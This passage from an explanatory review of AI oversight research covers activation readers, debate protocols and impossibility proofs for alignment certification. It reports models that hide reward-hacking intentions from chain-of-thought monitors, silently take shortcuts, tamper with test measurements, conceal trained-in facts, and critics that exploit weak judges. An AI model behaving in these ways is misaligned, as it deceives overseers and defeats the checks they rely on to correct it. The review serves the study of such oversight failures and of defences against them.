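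Such readers can find things that a model's output leaves out. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that Anthropic used them while training Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions contain knowledge that a model cannot easily report. They asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, the model did better when it read descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The test is less useful for stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

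The descriptions are often false, though. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that in the original work, false claims about the input text did not become rarer with training. A good reconstruction doesn't require a useful explanation either, since a description that repeated the input text could let the second copy recover the activation. The title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) refers to this kind of gap between reconstruction and explanation. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period after the first 100 training steps, even as the reconstructions kept improving.

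Bazzani and Mossing tried to fix the false claims by having another model reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Adding the reward only for the last 50 steps made the descriptions substantially more accurate.

Another of their tests comes closer to the difference between an honest model and a simulator. Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When it got the last question wrong, the reader's description had to show whether the mark had caused the mistake. Neither longer training nor better readers improved the results much. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

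That would be a serious limitation for feedback from internals. When the engineer gets a question right, the honest checker and the simulator give the same true answer. They differ in what they would have answered if the engineer had been wrong. A tool that reads the activations can tell them apart on such questions only if that difference leaves a trace there.

### What happens when training acts on the reasoning

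The main objection to using a reader in training is that the model can learn to avoid detection instead of to be honest. The best evidence comes from written reasoning, the text that many models produce before they answer. Developers often read this text, or have another model read it, to check whether a model is exploiting a flaw in its task.

OpenAI researchers found in *CoT Monitoring* that a weaker model, GPT-4o, could detect such exploits in the reasoning of a stronger one, o3-mini. Including the monitor's verdict in the training reward produced more capable and better-behaved models as long as the optimisation was light. But thezvi writes in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that under enough optimisation pressure, the models learned to hide their intentions in the reasoning. He advises developers never to train on the technique they use to find misbehaviour.

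Google later estimated the effect of training on written reasoning by analysing a small existing run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning. But solutions with the features of a shortcut became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

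Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and the 26 percent increase applies to that number. It would take 1,260 at the end. Silent shortcuts would rise from 112 to about 459, while those it discussed would fall only from 888 to about 801. Anyone counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

In a comparable run after "thought visibility was removed", the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. Google took this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning had caused the decline in the other run.

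Activations may be harder to disguise than written reasoning, because the model uses them to compute its answer. A model can rephrase its reasoning with little effect on the answer, but changing its activations may make the answer worse. Still, to disguise them, the model only needs to represent the same information in a form the reader doesn't recognise.

Developers could keep a second reader out of training as a check. If the training reader flags fewer and fewer lies while the second one keeps finding them, the model is probably learning to evade the training reader. If both stop finding lies, the model may have become honest or may have learned to evade both.

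### Penalties that favour the honest model

Developers can also leave the feedback unchanged and try to make training favour the honest model. When two models earn the same reward, even a small penalty on some other difference between them determines which one training favours. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complexity, computation time and inconsistency.

The argument for penalizing computation time is that a simulator has to compute more than an honest model. The vault's predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so an honest model only has to translate the result. A simulator must also compute what a person would infer from the footage.

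The table uses invented numbers to show how this could help even when some of the engineer's labels are wrong. The crude checker tests only for common faults.

| Model | Points from the labels | Units of computation | Score at 1 point per unit | Score at 3 points per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest checker | 970 | 40 | 930 | 850 |
| Engineer simulator | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 700 |
| Crude checker | 900 | 5 | 895 | 885 |

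With a penalty of one point per unit, the honest checker scores highest despite losing 30 points to mistaken labels. With a penalty of three points per unit, the crude checker scores highest, so developers who set the penalty too high get an incompetent model. If the honest checker needed 100 units and the simulator 40, any penalty would favor the simulator over the honest checker.

In Christiano and colleagues' Game of Life example, simulating people may take less computation and less memory than honest reporting, so the example counts against a penalty on complexity as well as one on computation.

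Developers could ask a model in many ways whether the diamond is in the vault and penalize conflicting answers, since true answers never contradict one another. This would expose a model that simulates people with muddled beliefs. But people who see convincing fake footage can have consistent beliefs about a vault with a diamond in it, and a model that simulates them would pass. An honest model that makes occasional mistakes might even score worse.

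All three penalties therefore remove the tie, but none guarantees that the honest model benefits. Whether the honest model benefits depends on how real models represent what they know, which researchers can investigate with experiments.

### From easy questions to hard ones

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created 96 models that answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make systematic mistakes when "Bob" does. In one of the 12 sets of questions, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so the model accepts 25 + 31 = 66 when his name is in the prompt and 25 + 31 = 56 when Alice's is.

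They then trained probes on the activations from Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. Because Alice's answers are always correct, a probe could learn to detect either the right answer or the answer the model is about to give, which differ when Bob is in the prompt.

Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the right answer. The best method recovered 89 percent of the difference between an untruthful and a truthful baseline. It still recovered 75 percent of the difference when Mallen and colleagues trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

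The performance score is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen true statement above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. On average, the untruthful baseline scored 0.53 and the truthful one 0.87, which puts the best probe just under 0.8. Results varied a lot by subject. The same method recovered 88 percent of the difference between the baselines for multiplication but only 40 percent for a set of science questions.

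One method tested was a consistency penalty, which trains a probe, mostly without labels, to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. It recovered 54 percent of the difference in the harder test when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 percent when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. This may be partly because Bob's mistakes follow a rule, so they can be consistent too.

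These experiments are evidence that training on easy cases can lead to truthful answers, even when nothing in the training data requires them. But the probes were separate classifiers, and a large model that learns to answer questions may generalise differently. The models could also already produce the right answers, because they had learned to give them whenever Alice was in the prompt.

Mallen and colleagues needed questions with known answers to measure success, so even the hardest quarter was within human ability. The results show how well honesty carries over from easy questions to harder ones, but not whether it carries over to questions whose answers people can't check.

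A more recent approach trains the model to report on itself. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds an internal persona to reveal the model's latent knowledge. Unlike a separate reader, the persona has direct access to the model's internal states. Earlier research found that models explain their own computations better than other models can, which supports the idea.

Developers could similarly reward a model for admitting misbehaviour, such as tampering with a test it was supposed to pass. They would need to know when an admission was accurate, so they would train on misbehaviour they had planted or discovered. A model that confesses to all its misbehaviour would do well on those cases, but so would one that confesses only to what its overseers could find out. To tell these models apart, researchers would have to hide some kinds of misbehaviour from the people who reward the confessions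 and check whether the model still admits to them.

Karvonen and colleagues' study allows a related test because it uses models trained to conceal particular facts. Researchers who know the concealed facts can check whether honesty training makes a model reveal them. Success would show that the training can overcome deliberately instilled dishonesty. But dishonesty that arises unintentionally from mistaken rewards may be more widespread in the model or harder to recognise.

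### Training on cases that fool the evaluator

Developers can also broaden training to include situations where appearances are misleading. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four datasets for studying measurement tampering, which means manipulating several measurements so that a task appears to have succeeded when it hasn't. For instance, a coding model might alter the tests for its program so that they always pass.

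One set turns the guarded diamond into short computer programs. A "protector" and a "robber" each take several actions that affect a vault. Three measurements then check whether the diamond is still there by testing how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears in a printout. In one example, the robber takes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains and the protector has rewritten the code behind the other two measurements, so all three indicate that the diamond is safe.

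In the trusted group of examples, the programs are simple enough that the measurements are always right. In the untrusted group, some programs tamper with the measurements. A model trains on both groups, but without labels for what really happened in the untrusted one. It then has to distinguish real successes from fake ones.

| Untrusted training programs | Number |
|---|---|
| All measurements positive, diamond present | 8,000 |
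| All measurements positive, diamond gone | 2,000 |
| All measurements negative | 7,000 |
| Measurements disagree | 3,000 |

A model that treats the measurements as correct would be wrong about 2,000 of the 10,000 programs with three positive results. For each of the 3,000 programs with conflicting measurements, at least one measurement must be wrong. These programs are evidence that measurements can be wrong, but no label shows which ones are.

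The techniques that Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets, but none achieved the best possible performance. On the diamond programs, a model trained on the true labels solved the task easily, so the difficulty came from the missing labels and not from the programs.

Trusted examples could come from early in training, when an AI system is still imitating people and its overseers understand what it is doing. Later, after the system has learned to pursue rewards in its own way, the overseers may not know which of its successes are real.

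Adding cases in which the overseers know the measurements are wrong would rule out any model that only predicts the measurements, but not one that also accounts for what the overseers know. The planted faults in the code-checking example have the same limitation.

Researchers can use known cases to test how well a method detects kinds of tampering that were not in its training data. Suppose they have examples of 30 distinct kinds. They leave out one kind, train on the rest, test on the omitted kind, and repeat this for all 30. If the method detects every omitted kind, and the 30 are a random sample of all possible kinds, they can be 95 percent confident that it would miss fewer than about 10 percent of new kinds.

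The second condition is the weak point. People thought of all 30 kinds, and a capable system might find others precisely because people had missed them. Roger and colleagues also wrote the tampering into their examples themselves instead of training an AI system to find it, so their results don't show how a detector would perform against a system that had learned to get past it.

### A predictor without goals

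In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a more radical change, a system called Scientist AI that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals in the world. Its world model would generate theories that explain the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability of an answer.

Instead of settling on one theory, the system would give each a weight according to how well it fits the data and how short it is:

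*weight of a theory ∝ probability of the data under that theory × 2^(−length in bits)*

If two theories fit equally well, one that is three bits shorter gets eight times the weight. The system would then average their predictions using these weights. Ordinary training can put all the weight on one of several explanations that fit the data, and Bengio and colleagues regard this overconfidence as a danger.

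Suppose such a system has to learn what "correct" code is from the engineer's labels. The labels could indicate whether the code works or whether the engineer would approve it, and both theories fit the training data perfectly. If a new program contains a fault that the engineer would miss, it is incorrect under the first theory but correct under the second.

If the first theory is three bits shorter, the two get weights of 8/9 and 1/9, and the system gives the program an 11 percent chance of being correct. If the second is three bits shorter, the figure is 89 percent. The system accurately reports the average of its theories in both cases, but in the second its answer is about as misleading as the simulator's.

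Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. They define an "agent" as anything that produces answers suited to its circumstances, whether or not it has goals or can act. A predictor trained on an evaluator's verdicts can therefore learn to predict the verdicts instead of the truth.

Scientist AI might still avoid the theorem if its training objective has a single best solution, as Bengio and colleagues intend. The system would approach that solution as it gets more computing power, and several different models could no longer tie for best. But the best solution depends on the preference for short theories, so the proposal faces the same question as a penalty on complexity. Bengio and colleagues expect this preference to favour honest theories without hidden agendas, but the Game of Life example suggests that imitating people could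 sometimes be simpler.

The proposal also depends on approximations, since no computer could consider every possible theory. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, researchers had tested the relevant methods only in specialised areas with short theories, using networks much smaller than the leading AI models.

Averaging over theories would be useful even if the system could not tell which one is right. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it as a guardrail that blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts serious harm. If the limit were a 1 percent chance of harm, an 11 percent chance that the diamond is gone would be enough to reject a plan. But the guardrail would also reject many good plans because false but plausible theories predict harm.

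### What could take the place of certainty

None of these methods restores the guarantee that the theorem rules out. Each could support a weaker claim, and developers who use the method should state that claim and what it leaves out.

| Change | Claim that could replace certainty | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from internals | A reader kept out of training catches a measured share of known lies | Lies in a form that the reader doesn't recognise |
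| A preference for honesty | Honesty learned on easy questions carries over to harder ones at a measured rate | Questions harder than any that people can check |
| Training on misleading cases | The model detects a measured share of the kinds of tampering left out of training | Kinds of tampering that nobody thought of |
| Scientist AI | The system gives a probability that takes account of competing theories | Errors in the weights or the approximations |

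The measured rates all come from cases where someone knows the right answer. A stronger evaluator would let developers measure these rates on harder questions.

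## Debate as a way to strengthen the evaluator

The elicitation theorem applies only if the evaluator makes some mistakes, but once a model knows more than any expert, developers can't remove those mistakes by hiring a better expert. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second, equally capable model to help the evaluator, with the second model gaining whenever the first one loses.

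In the basic game, both models see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. If one model says that a program works and the other replies that line 212 fails when the input is empty, the judge only has to check line 212.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, classify the failure of a similar claim as a weakness specific to debate, so other safety methods might still work where debate doesn't.

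### One line of a disputed sum

Suppose a firm has eight invoices, for $12, $7, $30, $5, $21, $9, $14 and $2. They add up to $100, but Alice, one of the debaters, claims they add up to $110. The judge has no time to check the sum, so the judge asks Alice for the total of each half and asks Bob, the other debater, which total is wrong. They repeat this with the half Bob picks until only one invoice is in dispute.

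| Round | Alice's figures | Bob disputes | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First four invoices 54, last four 56 | The last four | 46 |
| 2 | Fifth and sixth 30, seventh and eighth 26 | The seventh and eighth | 16 |
| 3 | Seventh 24, eighth 2 | The seventh | 14 |

In each round the judge checks that Alice's two figures add up to the one in dispute. At the end the judge looks at the seventh invoice, sees 14 instead of 24, and declares Bob the winner. If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of her two figures must be wrong too, however she splits it. If her total is right, she can give the true figure every time, and Bob has no error to expose. With a million invoices the debate would take 20 rounds, and the judge would still look at only one invoice.

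Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers, and they prove a general theorem. If the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge whose computing time grows only as a fixed power of the question's length can settle any question in the class PSPACE. This class contains the questions that a computer can answer with similarly limited memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. One example is which player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Without an opponent to find flaws, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers come with a short proof.

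### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob wins the argument about the invoices because he can work out which half is wrong. A debater with unlimited computing power can always do this, but a real one may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, most of which Barnes and Christiano could block. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. They addressed this with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate has gone since.

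"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" offers no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate. Its example is RSA-2048, a number used in cryptography. A quick test shows that the number has smaller factors, but finding them is far harder. A dishonest debater can pick some number *X* and claim that RSA-2048 has no factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. If they keep splitting the range, they will almost certainly end at a small range that contains no factor, and the dishonest debater wins.

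Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to be a problem, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that type. But as far as they could tell, less obvious versions existed for all the physics questions they were studying. To build one, the dishonest debater repeatedly adds a plausible subclaim that supports the wrong answer and has about a 50 percent chance of being true. If ten such subclaims are independent, the chance that at least one is false is 99.9 percent, but even the dishonest debater doesn't know which are false.

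The difficulty is again one of indistinguishability. When an opponent insists that an argument contains an error somewhere, the judge cannot tell whether the argument is sound and the opponent dishonest, or the argument is flawed and the opponent honest. If one of an argument's 10,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 100 at random will find the error only 1 percent of the time.

Barnes and Christiano did not prove that no protocol could tell these situations apart. They concluded that, with the rules they had, a judge could trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws. This requires the argument to be short, or robust enough to fail only when many of its steps are wrong.

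### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by making Alice commit to every step in advance. The simplest version of their protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. Bob names one step that he considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

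An honest Bob can go through the steps one by one, so Alice can't hide a flaw by leaving part of the argument implicit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for a task of *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than *T*, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not depend on *T*.

The paper extends the result to judgments on which people differ. For example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out one study as flawed. She must estimate what share of people would agree with that decision, say three quarters. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate.

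This version needs an extra assumption, because small errors in many such estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that if every estimate is off by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K* times that amount. The number of human judgments grows with *K*², so the protocol saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*. Even a constant number of judgments can be large. With *K* = 1, the formula in their protocol requires millions of samples of the disputed judgment, although the constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary.

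The larger restriction is that debate requires an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. An experienced engineer may be justifiably confident that a program has a fault without being able to explain why in steps a layperson could follow. A model may know many things this way, from patterns in its data, and in those cases Alice has no such argument to write down.

### Making one debater estimate

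Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to arguments that the debaters expand only in part. Alice, the prover, still divides her argument into subclaims, but Bob no longer has to find the false one. He is the estimator, and only has to give probabilities:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
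2. Alice lists a few subclaims that would settle the question.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
4. Alice can bet that Bob's earlier estimate was too high or too low. She gains if his new estimates bear her out and loses if they point the other way.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process for it with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's new estimates in settling the bet.

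Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and bets that his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten, so her average gain is zero and obfuscation no longer gives her an advantage.

But Bob could give the same estimates when all ten subclaims are true. He could then maintain that the conclusion is probably false while being only ten percentage points off on each subclaim, and an honest Alice would gain little by correcting him. To exclude such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the argument is stable. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most *ε*, then

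*P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε*

where a smaller *ρ* (rho) means a more stable argument. An argument that needs all ten subclaims has *ρ* = 10, because a 10 percent chance of error in each can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* = 4. Bob would then have to misjudge at least one study by 25 percentage points or more to deny the conclusion with certainty, which gives Alice a much better bet.

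In the theorem, *d* is the number of levels in the argument. If Alice is honest, can answer all the subclaims and has a stable argument, she can expect at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) points on almost every question, whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that limits her average score to that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly.

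With three levels, the honest payoff is 1/256 when *ρ* = 4 and 1/10,000 when *ρ* = 10. Training therefore has to detect a smaller difference between honesty and dishonesty when the argument is less stable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, which is true only if each claim has few subclaims. Their limit on the size of Bob's computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim, and with ten subclaims this factor alone is about a billion. The proof also constructs Bob from the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not whether training would find him.

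### How close this comes to the history of consensus

Of the work on overseeing AI described so far, prover-estimator debate most closely resembles what happened after 1985. Researchers found an obstacle, traced it to indistinguishability, and added an assumption that restores a guarantee.

The consequences are also relatively harmless when the assumption fails. If an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may be unable to win with it, but a dishonest Alice gains no advantage, much as bad timing can stall Paxos but not make it produce a wrong result. The judge does miss some correct answers, including some that both debaters know are correct. Among the arguments that troubled Barnes and Christiano, the protocol rejects sound and flawed ones alike.

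Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, started from an impossibility theorem and arrived at a similar assumption. They wanted to remove the second debater, since two models may not be equally capable or may have no incentive to oppose each other. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved that a single model cannot efficiently convince a judge of the result of every computation that relies on human judgments. Some computations depend on all of those judgments being right, so the judge would have to check each one.

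Chen and colleagues therefore assume that changing a small share of the judgments would not change the result, which makes spot checks enough. If the result could be wrong only when more than 1 percent of the judgments are wrong, 300 random checks would find an error in at least 95 percent of the cases where the result is wrong.

The analogy with consensus is incomplete in other ways. Researchers have proved which failure detector is the weakest that makes consensus possible, but it is not yet known whether debate needs stability. An earlier version of the prover-estimator theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error.

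Stability is also hard to check on real questions. Anyone can calculate *ρ* for a majority vote, because the rule for combining the subclaims is explicit. For an argument in ordinary language, someone has to judge how the conclusion would change if some of the subclaims were false. Developers could test this on questions that experts have already settled, by altering a few subclaims and seeing whether the experts' conclusion changes. But arguments about unsettled questions may be less stable, so the results may not carry over. Engineers avoid this problem with network delays because they can measure them in the system they will actually use.

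Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer one check. If Alice's average payoff after training reaches the level an honest prover would get, she is answering nearly all questions correctly. Developers can see this payoff without knowing the right answers, but it is informative only if Bob is well trained and the human judgments in the last round are right. Because it is an average, it would not reveal a model that lies on a few important questions.

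### Experiments with weaker judges

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often oversight by debate would succeed when models are more capable than their judges. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players and in which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 percent. For a system 400 points above the first trusted judge, they estimated a success rate of 51.7 percent, even with models of intermediate ability used between the two. The rate was lower still for stronger systems.

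On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Engels and colleagues assumed that the two debaters would really oppose each other, though advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

Debate may still be useful when the gap is large. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate, in which one model proposed an answer and a critic agreed or disagreed with it, with letting the first model defend its answer unopposed. The last column of the table gives the change in a 100-point score for how well the judge recognised both right and wrong answers.

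| Debater and judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |

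Debate helped in the two pairings with the largest gaps and in the one with the smallest. In these three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the long, branching arguments for which theorists designed their protocols.

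Training is a harder test, because the debaters can learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while the accuracy of its answers fell. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent and kept accuracy high for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but an extra round of debate compensated.

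The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they expect that critics will usually exploit the judge without some such restriction. The limit can also prevent an honest critic from explaining a complicated error.

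*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which debate made people's judgments more accurate. The judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. Combining several judges' votes in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

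The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although the fall could be due to chance. Developers who want to save human time by using AI judges therefore can't assume that debate will help those judges as it helps people.

### When the last step is a matter of judgment

Every protocol in this section ends with a question that a person is supposed to answer correctly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) object in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that some questions don't break down into ones a person can answer correctly. Irving, who helped invent debate, is one of the paper's four authors.

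Bowkis and colleagues consider the task of deciding whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing goals of its own. One part might be judging how relevant an experiment on a different, deliberately misaligned model is to the new system. Experts may disagree about that, and a mistake could invalidate the whole assessment. Breaking up the task still helps if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is the case.

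The 2023 protocol can handle disagreement, since Alice only has to predict how many people would agree with her, but it can't correct an error that most people share. If three quarters of experts wrongly consider an experiment relevant, Alice wins by predicting three quarters. Debate leaves such errors in place, so the elicitation theorem still applies to them.

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that existing protocols are poor at combining evidence whose errors are related. Ten papers may each give a judge convincing evidence that a system is safe, but they provide much less support if they share a mistaken assumption. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this by having Bob estimate how likely the subclaims are to be true together. He still has to know or learn how their errors are related, and the size of his task is why a large number of subclaims is so demanding.

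In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such protocols in production. This was a remark in their review of earlier research, not a survey result, and laboratories don't publish everything about how they train their models.

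## Proofs that deception and misalignment cannot be detected

Developers can also leave a model's training as it is and check the result by testing the model, reading its activations, or screening prompts and answers while people use it. Researchers have published impossibility proofs about all of these checks. Most of the proofs concern misalignment in general, meaning any tendency to act against the developers' intentions, whether or not the model is deceptive.

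### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, studies certifiers, which are procedures that examine an AI system and declare it aligned or not. A certifier is sound if every system it certifies is aligned, and complete if it certifies every aligned system. It is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal argues that no certifier can be all three when alignment means behaving correctly on an unlimited range of inputs. Any two are possible together:

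| Properties | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Exact solvers for small neural networks | The running time can grow exponentially |
| Sound and tractable | Tools that calculate limits on a network's output over a region of inputs | The certificate covers only that region |
| Complete and tractable | Certifying every system | Misaligned systems pass too |

Agarwal's last row covers today's benchmarks and red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They are quick and widely applicable, but a misaligned system can pass them.

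Part of the argument rests on Rice's theorem of 1953, which applies to programs in a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation. Under the theorem, if some programs have a property concerning what they do and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Suppose a perfect safety certifier exists, and that doing nothing counts as safe. To find out whether a program *P* stops, we build a system that runs *P* and then does something unsafe. This system is unsafe if *P* stops and safe if it doesn't, so the certifier would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If doing nothing counts as unsafe, the same argument works with a system that does something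 safe after running *P*.

Rice's theorem covers only properties of a program's behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that an algorithm can decide structural questions, such as whether a program's description has at most 100 states. A more important limit is that the theorem rules out a certifier that works for *every* program, but developers usually want to certify one system, which they designed themselves.

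In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) therefore propose building both alignment and a guarantee of halting into the system's architecture. Gumbau Mezquita, who reaches a trilemma similar to Agarwal's, accepts that the safety of a single finite system is decidable. But deciding it may take an impractical amount of computing, and no general algorithm can predict whether a certified system will still be safe after it modifies itself. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) doubts that Rice's theorem applies so widely, and concludes that the theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral or contained.

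Agarwal also notes that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to deployed language models, which are not Turing-complete because they calculate with finite precision and have a fixed context window, a limit on how much text they can process at once. For these models, Agarwal relies on a weaker result, that checking even simple properties of ordinary neural networks is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a practical amount of time. This too is a worst-case result, so particular cases can still be easy.

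A fixed context window also makes the number of possible inputs finite, but there are still far too many to test. A model that reads up to 1,000 tokens, each one of 50,000 possible words or word fragments, has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs of full length.

### One query at 0.05

Agarwal's other obstacle is a lack of evidence. A tractable certifier can run only a limited number of tests, and an aligned system and a misaligned one may give the same answers to all of them. The certifier then has to treat them alike, so it either certifies the misaligned system and is unsound, or rejects the aligned one and is incomplete.

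The paper illustrates this with a system that has a single setting, θ, between 0 and 1. Given a number *x* in the same range, the system outputs 1 if *x* is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 percent of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05. Agarwal compares an aligned system with θ = 0.04 to a misaligned one with θ = 0.06. Their outputs differ only when *x* is between 0.04 and 0.06, so a certifier that tests only inputs outside that interval cannot distinguish them.

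But a single query at 0.05 separates the two systems, and nearly all others like them.

| θ | Output at 0.05 | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.051 | 0 | No |
| 0.06 | 0 | No |

A certifier that passes a system whenever this output is 1 never certifies a misaligned system, and it rejects an aligned one only when θ is exactly 0.05. Testing at a slightly higher threshold would let that system pass, but would also pass some misaligned systems with θ just above 0.05. So no certifier that makes finitely many queries is both sound and complete, but this one fails only at θ = 0.05, which would not matter to developers who could tolerate an error of a millionth.

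Agarwal also derives a larger gap. With nine evenly spaced queries from 0.1 to 0.9, a sound certifier has to reject every aligned system, because all of them give the same answers as a misaligned one with θ = 0.09. In general, *n* queries leave a gap at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) wide. But the proof places the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the certifier's queries are fixed. If the boundary is known in advance to be at 0.05, the certifier can test there.

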